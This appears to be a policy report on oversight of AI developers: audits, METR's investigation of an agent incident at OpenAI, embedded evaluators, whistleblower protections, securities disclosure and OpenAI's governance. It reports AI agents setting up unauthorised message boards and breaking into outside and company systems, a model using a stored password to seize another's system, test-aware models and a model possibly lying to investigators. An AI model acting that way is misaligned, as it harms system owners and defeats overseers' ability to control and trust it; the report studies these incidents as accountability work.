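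*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives better evidence that the choice of auditor matters. Factories there had to hire their own auditors to measure pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and have others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

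The experiment changed several things at once, and a chimney's emissions are easier to remeasure than a company's safety culture. Still, a state with a register of qualified auditors could assign them to developers and collect the fee itself, though none has done so.

### The outside review of the Hugging Face incident

An audit checks routine compliance, whereas an investigation responds to something that has gone wrong. OpenAI allowed an investigation in the summer of 2026, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms with unusual care.

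Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR could state whether a removal was important to its conclusions. METR wrote that no removals were important to its conclusions except those it marked.

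The researchers gained some independence by pointing out that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI had selected that set of about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. It then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board.

The limits on scope were more serious, and because of them METR could not determine when managers learned of the early warnings or whether they responded reasonably. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation and its repair plans. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but METR did not report when those researchers had learned this or whom they had told.

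They also had doubts about some of the material they could examine. There was too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and said it could not rule out that the model had lied.

METR acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in had affected its "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction. This seems a strong argument against relying on invitations. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted developers to give investigators the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. The federal agency can subpoena records and publish its findings without the airline's permission.

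### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester with continuing access inside a developer. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Reuters found that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish during the difficult negotiations that followed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports this finding and gives the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

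| Evaluator | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; can publish without approval |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays; more limited access so far |
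| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
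| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute those in public without revealing what was removed. METR does not see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged material. The exclusion of privileged material could matter after an accident, because lawyers often run a company's internal inquiry, and their records may be the best evidence of what executives knew.

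Accenture is a less convincing choice as an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but Andersen could also have survived losing Enron's and still gave in to its client.

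OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

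Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo does have the right to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. It can also explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the deal. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment, a conclusion that is hard to dispute.

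These restrictions matter more for investigating managers than for testing models. To find out whether a model schemes against its developer, evaluators mostly need the model, its training data and records of its behaviour, and OpenAI is sharing a good deal of that. They would need the relevant messages and the freedom to talk to whoever sent them to find out whether a manager ignored a warning, but none of OpenAI's four evaluators has been asked to investigate that.

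### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what managers knew, but until 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported the practice in May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed. Vox then obtained company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. The signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but nobody could have checked his denial without the leak. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

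In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law.

Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish or gag a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, as Wilson Sonsini notes. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses one of those officers or directors, the company does not have to share it with that person. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois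 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar channel in Illinois, where employees can also use the attorney general's hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger they report must be catastrophic as the law defines it. An OpenAI responder who disagreed on 27 June with letting the test continue would probably have had a job that qualified, but might have struggled to show that an agent with administrator rights on a software server threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not mention journalists or embedded evaluators, so an employee who confided in Apollo might not be covered.

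The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending federal bill, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities and dangers to Congress, federal agencies or their employer. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Anyone dismissed for reporting could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away.

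Whistleblowers need legal protection even when they report internally. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the company's accounting. Within days an outside lawyer advised Enron on the risks of dismissing her and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of listed companies that protection the following year, but it covers reports of fraud, so it may not protect someone who reports a dangerous test.

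Former employees contributed mostly warnings and criticism to the public debate in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September before his shares vested, warned that AI could kill all humans. Kokotajlo now works mainly on forecasts of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers objected to the terms for the company's embedded evaluators. These people are more credible because they were willing to give up money or jobs, but a warning about where AI is heading gives a court or board no evidence of what a particular chief executive knew. Devin Kim's evidence to the New York City Council about xAI came closer to showing this, because it concerned a company policy he had seen himself.

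## What stock-market rules make AI companies and their chief executives disclose

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects whistleblowers at listed companies, also requires those companies' chief executives to sign off on what the companies tell investors. Anthropic came under these rules when it went public in November 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had gone public that June. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for more than a decade, and OpenAI is still private.

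The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires a company to give investors the important facts and can penalise anyone who misleads them. It does not decide whether the company's products are safe or its shares are worth buying. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on the document's accuracy.

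### What a listed company has to tell investors

| Document | When | What the chief executive risks |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement, which includes the prospectus given to buyers | Before the company sells shares | Signs it, and buyers can sue over a material error or omission without proving intent; reasonable care is a defence for the executive but not the company |
| Annual and interim reports | Every year and, traditionally, every quarter | Certifies each one; a wilfully false certification can bring 20 years in prison |
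| Current report, on Form 8-K | Usually within four business days of certain events, such as a chief executive's departure | Penalties if it misleads investors |
| Press releases, interviews and posts | Whenever the company chooses | The same |

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify a company's reports in two ways. In one certification, they state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the company's "disclosure controls", the procedures for getting important information to the people who decide what to publish. In the other, which carries the criminal penalties, they state that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. Dario Amodei will probably sign his first certifications in early 2027, with Anthropic's annual report.

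Disclosure controls matter most for safety, because an executive cannot disclose a danger that nobody has reported upwards. In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial, a title insurer, $487,616 for inadequate disclosure controls after a flaw exposed customers' documents. Its security staff had found the flaw months before a journalist did, but the executives who made the company's public statements did not know this. The SEC did not have to show that anyone had lied. At OpenAI, responders traced unauthorised activity to a test on 27 June, but a week later the leaders of incident response apparently did not grasp its significance. A listed developer with that history could face the same charge, though First American's fine was small and fell on the company, not its executives.

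### What "material" leaves out

Most of these duties cover only material facts. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It added in 1988 that whether a possible event is material depends on how likely it is and how large it would be.

For a company worth $1.1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy the company is an expected loss to shareholders of $11 billion. Any investor would want to know about that. But if a model did $1 billion of damage to other people, enough to count as a catastrophe in California, shareholders would lose about 0.09% of the company's value if it paid for all the damage, and might lose nothing if it paid for none.

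The test also gives odd results for the most extreme risks. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so Anthropic's bankruptcy and the death of everyone on Earth are equally bad for them as investors. The State of AI, a commentary site, made a similar point before the filing, writing that risk disclosures assume the worst outcome is financial.

Harm to outsiders becomes material when it also hurts the company's business. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. So the same accident may be material at one company but not at another. Anthropic markets itself on safety, so a break-in by one of its models could matter more to its investors than a similar one would to Alphabet's.

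Alphabet was subject to all these rules when its Gemini model broke into three companies, but the public learned of it only after a newspaper asked. Alphabet could reasonably have thought the break-ins too small to matter to shareholders in a company of its size. A company also doesn't have to publish every material fact immediately. It can usually stay silent unless a particular rule requires disclosure or its silence would make something it has said misleading.

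In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to the events that companies must report promptly. The rule covers only incidents that endanger the reporting company's own systems or data, so it does not fit a case where a developer's agents attack someone else.

### Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission without giving a price or the number of shares. Reuters obtained a later draft in September, and risk factors filled about 80 of its 261 pages. They filled 93 of 335 pages in the public version of 26 October, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

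Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It added that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also admitted that it relies on judgement to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may get this wrong.

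The warnings usually end by describing harm to the company. Anthropic, for example, warned that a serious accident with any developer's model could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business". The document is meant to tell buyers how they might lose money, which explains this strange wording in a passage about mass death.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic's September draft described models' awareness that they are being tested as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*, the company also conceded that it might notice a sharp acceleration in AI development only after it had happened, because its indicators lag.

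CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, victims could recover little beyond what the developer could pay.

### The break-ins and the cost of safety

Anthropic also told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error in the tests, which an outside partner designed, had left the models connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model, given an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had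 found no sign that the models coordinated or tried to evade human oversight.

Anthropic had described three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and disclosed a fourth in September, so NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* appears to be wrong in calling them previously undisclosed. The registration statement therefore gave the public little new information about them, but it made the company, and the executives and directors who signed it, liable to buyers of the shares if its account of the incidents was materially wrong.

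Anthropic was more open about how safety work could hurt its business. It had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft, and it warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. In the September draft it called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were uncertain, but did not state how much it spent. It had said elsewhere that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. An investor or regulator judging whether Amodei puts safety first would want quarterly figures in dollars.

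Anthropic's financial disclosures show why a long pause would be difficult. An amended filing of 2 November listed about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit in the second. Its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover a delay of weeks, but during a long one it would be paying for computers it was not fully using.

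None of this deterred buyers. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining to January. If Anthropic had already decided on the delay when it sold the shares, buyers might have argued that the prospectus should have mentioned it. But the shares rose on the day of the announcement, so buyers would have struggled to show that the omission had cost them money.

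### SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI

SpaceX gave about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus to risk factors. The comparison with Anthropic is rough, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet and has less reason to dwell on AI. Alphabet and Meta also have less reason to dwell on AI because of their size. Their recent annual reports warn that AI could produce harmful or inaccurate content, infringe copyright, weaken cybersecurity or damage their reputations. These are real risks to a large advertising business, but the reports contain nothing like Anthropic's warnings about human extinction.

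OpenAI filed a confidential draft for an IPO in June but does not plan to list before 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Until it lists, it need not publish risk factors or regular financial reports, and Altman need not certify anything to the SEC. Outsiders must rely on what OpenAI volunteers and on what its listed partners report about their dealings with it. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, when it was still private and had filed nothing itself.

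If OpenAI had been publicly traded that summer, it would probably have had to tell investors about any of its training pauses that threatened revenue, and later about California's lawsuit. It is unclear whether it would have had to report the warnings of May and June.

Private companies are still subject to the laws against securities fraud. In 2018 the SEC charged Elizabeth Holmes, who ran the private blood-testing company Theranos, with misleading investors about its technology. She settled, agreeing to a $500,000 penalty and a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Altman could be liable if he told a material lie about safety to someone buying OpenAI shares privately.

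### The SEC's case against Boeing and Muilenburg

The closest precedent for AI safety is a case about a chief executive's public statements rather than company filings. In September 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors about the 737 MAX. Neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

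After the first crash, in October 2018, an internal safety review concluded that the MCAS flight-control software posed a safety issue, and Boeing began to redesign it. Muilenburg nevertheless edited and approved a press release, issued by the company in November, that called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The release emphasised possible errors by pilots and maintenance staff and did not mention the internal finding. After the second crash, Muilenburg told investors and journalists that there had been no gap in the aircraft's certification process, although he knew of information suggesting otherwise.

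The SEC found that Boeing and Muilenburg had been negligent, which is much easier to prove than intent to deceive. The case is therefore a warning to AI executives who call a model safe while staff are still dealing with evidence that it is not.

Muilenburg's $1 million penalty was light, at about 4% of his pay for 2018, and he paid it nearly four years after the press release. The money went towards compensating investors, not the victims' families. The case also depended on the severe financial damage the crashes did to Boeing when regulators grounded its most important aircraft. The SEC would have a weaker case against an AI developer whose model harmed outsiders but kept selling.

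### Whether risk factors are worth reading

Critics dismiss risk factors as boilerplate that lawyers write to protect the company from shareholders. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* called Anthropic's document "a fair example of the genre" and quoted its warning that there was "no assurance" its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks would succeed. If a catastrophe happened, a shareholder who had read that warning would struggle to claim that Anthropic had promised those efforts would work.

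Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objected that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, has publicly put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%. Mowshowitz still thought that the important parts of the filing counted. Securities rules also limit publicity before a share sale, and Anthropic declined to answer the columnist's questions for that reason.

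I think he is right, for two reasons. A warning protects a company only against claims by investors, and someone whose systems a model breaks into never agreed to the risks in a prospectus. That person could also use the warning to show that the company had foreseen the danger. Anthropic's general warnings are weak evidence that it had, because any competent lawyer would include them. Its account of a model using a stored password to take over a stranger's system is much stronger evidence. After 26 October, Amodei could not plausibly claim not to have known this could happen.

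Courts have also limited companies' use of hypothetical risk warnings. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for years. An internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would almost guarantee that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose it, and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, reasoning that a warning about something that might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

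That ruling binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic is based. If another of its models breaks into an outside system before the first annual report, and the break-in is serious enough to matter to investors, Anthropic would take a considerable legal risk by describing such incidents there only as a possibility.

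## OpenAI: nonprofit control, the safety committee and the 2023 dismissal

While OpenAI remains private, Altman answers mainly to a board of directors, most of whom also run the charity that controls the company. In principle, this makes him fairly easy to dismiss. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive five days later.

### The Foundation and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It announced its present structure on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Foundation then owned 26% of the business, Microsoft roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees 47%, according to OpenAI's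 *Our structure*.

The Foundation controls the Group through its Class N shares, the only shares that can elect the Group's directors. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but cannot elect any. The Foundation can also remove directors, though Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the reorganisation, described this power in November 2025 as non-exclusive. This means someone else, presumably the other shareholders, can also remove a director, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

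Dismissing Altman today would require a vote by the Group's directors. If they refused, the Foundation's board could replace them, but the two boards have nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the reorganisation, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021. Both can attend the Group's board meetings but cannot vote.

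OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap between the two boards prevents deadlock, but it leaves the Foundation with few directors who could independently review a decision of the Group's board. The Foundation's board also fills its own seats, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to elect directors.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Two state officials had a say in the reorganisation because it involved a charity's assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. OpenAI first proposed that the nonprofit give up its oversight of the business, but dropped that plan under pressure from both offices.

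Each attorney general then agreed not to object, on conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out a longer set that OpenAI signed. The most important for a chief executive are these:

- On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
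- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the Group.
- The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or let any other shares vote for directors.
- California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a reduction in its Class N rights.
- The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the California office every quarter.

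Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes over it. But its terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so an injured outsider probably could not sue to enforce them. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

The mission-only rule is unusually strict. A director who voted to delay a model at great cost could cite the company's charter as a defence against angry investors. But the rule has two weaknesses. First, it governs what directors consider, so it does not clearly cover decisions that managers never bring to the board, such as which test runs to monitor. Second, the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to support opposite conclusions. A director could sincerely believe that a quick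 release serves humanity because the model might help cure diseases or keep a more reckless rival from getting ahead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while also calling for limits on it.

OpenAI has also not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a September review of the company's compliance.

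### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) reported in September that Altman had left the committee and that it could now delay a launch until its safety concerns were met. Kolter became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Christiano joined in September 2026.

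The two agreements of 2025 put the committee's powers on a firmer footing.

| Power | Over a release | Over training and internal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee and review safety practices | Yes | Yes, since the agreements cover "model development" |
| Approve or refuse the Group's actions on safety and security | Yes | Probably, but the details are in an unpublished contract |
| Require protective measures | Yes, up to halting the release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Probably, but neither agreement mentions halting a run |
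| See information | The chair receives whatever the Group's board receives on safety | The same |

The committee can therefore stop a release, but it is doubtful whether it can stop a training run or an internal test. California describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, and that practice centred on launches. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could then delay those releases. A company lawyer could argue that the committee's veto still applies only at release.

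This matters for the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that caused most of the damage. The committee could have demanded better isolation for the test if it had known about the danger. But the agreements guarantee its chair only the information that the Group's board gets, so a warning that managers keep from the directors would not reach him either.

### The dismissal of November 2023

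Four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023: D'Angelo; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two were Altman and Brockman, then the chair. In its announcement, the board gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and had hindered its work. It gave no examples.

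| Date in 2023 | The board | Altman, the staff and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Dismisses Altman, makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removes Brockman as chair | Microsoft learns shortly before the public does; Brockman resigns |
| Saturday 18 November | Comes under pressure from investors and staff to reverse its decision | A senior manager tells staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not misconduct or safety |
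| Sunday 19 November | Negotiates with Altman, then replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch | Altman visits OpenAI's offices for the talks |
| Monday 20 November | Faces a letter demanding that it resign | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who follow; more than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to go; Sutskever signs their letter |
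| Tuesday 21 November | Agrees late in the evening to Altman's return and to a new board | Altman and Brockman go back to OpenAI |

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but it reversed the decision without a court ruling because it couldn't run the company without the staff, who wanted him back. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and had no seat on the board, made the staff's threat to leave credible by offering them all jobs. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

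The board weakened its own position by not explaining what Altman had done. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. A fuller account may or may not have changed many minds, but without one the board's few supporters had no specifics to use in its defence.

The new board's first members were D'Angelo; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the review. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that his conduct "did not mandate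 removal". It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but in haste and without letting Altman answer its concerns. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published.

OpenAI did not publish the evidence behind these findings or explain which of Altman's statements the old board had distrusted. That May, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had already dealt with the matter. Some of the missing detail later emerged in sworn evidence in court.

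Toner's account and the review's finding on safety can both be true. The directors may have had no fears about a particular product but still concluded that they could not rely on what Altman told them. That would be reason enough for a board that oversees safety to act, because it gets most of its information from management.

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the whole reorganisation back to these five days. Of the four directors who voted against Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board, according to Inside Philanthropy.

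### What the committee is known to have done

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more data had held up a release anyway. He said nobody had pushed back. It isn't publicly known which models were delayed, for how long, or over what concerns.

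There is much less evidence about the summer of 2026. On 21 July, when it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its review had "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the unauthorised activity that staff saw in May and June, or about the decision to resume cyber evaluations on 7 July. In September TechCrunch reported that Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents, and that OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety.

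No public account shows that the committee ordered the August or September pause either. Altman and Brockman wrote that "we paused training and evaluation" in September and that this hurt OpenAI competitively, but "we" could mean the committee, the board or the two men. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, the known reason was its own researchers' concerns. Halting a release is the committee's clearest power, and it may have been about to use it, but nothing published shows that it took part in the decision.

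The committee's role in the release of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is almost as unclear. TechCrunch described the committee as having the final say on such launches, so it presumably let this one go ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first to do so, and the rollout began two days later. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became that capable, and had not yet done so. It would be useful to know whether the committee raised the same objection.

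The committee may lack the means to do more. Its members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired staff for its grants but had no chief executive. At the Musk trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may not reflect how he sees the committee, but it is a strange way to describe the nonprofit, because its main power over the business concerns safety.

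### Whether nonprofit control binds Altman

People who think this structure holds Altman to account can point to powers that few boards have. The Foundation can replace every director of the Group, investors cannot elect anyone, and a committee without Altman on it can block a product he wants to sell. Kolter testified that the committee has used this power at least twice. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who organised letters against the reorganisation, called the mission-only rule and the committee's authority "silver linings", according to Obsolete.

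The choice of Christiano also counts in the Foundation's favour. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term and did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce it enough. A board that wanted a quiet committee would probably not have picked him. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a publicity move, since the agreements required a second independent Foundation director by late October and it came during an uproar over safety. The board could have wanted both good publicity and a committee that would speak up, and Christiano's motives for joining matter more to the committee's work than the board's motives for asking him.

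Sceptics focus mostly on what happens when the board and the chief executive disagree. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory", since he saw no sign that the charity had ever made the business follow its values. That was too strong, because the nonprofit's board had tried to do this in 2023, but the attempt failed, which supports his broader point. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, and the new board came out of the deal that brought him back.

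Some directors also have business ties that could make them reluctant to confront Altman. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares. D'Angelo sits on the safety committee. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The agreements require most of the Group's directors to be independent, but the Group's own board decides who qualifies.

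Kolter's remark that nobody pushed back could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management could easily accept. The committee is not known to have overruled Altman on something he was determined to do, which would be the real test. Altman talks about such decisions as his own to announce, and his willingness to make them is welcome but is not a check on him. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* quotes him as happy to stand up in front of investors and tell them of a choice "extremely against your financial interest", made for the good of humanity.

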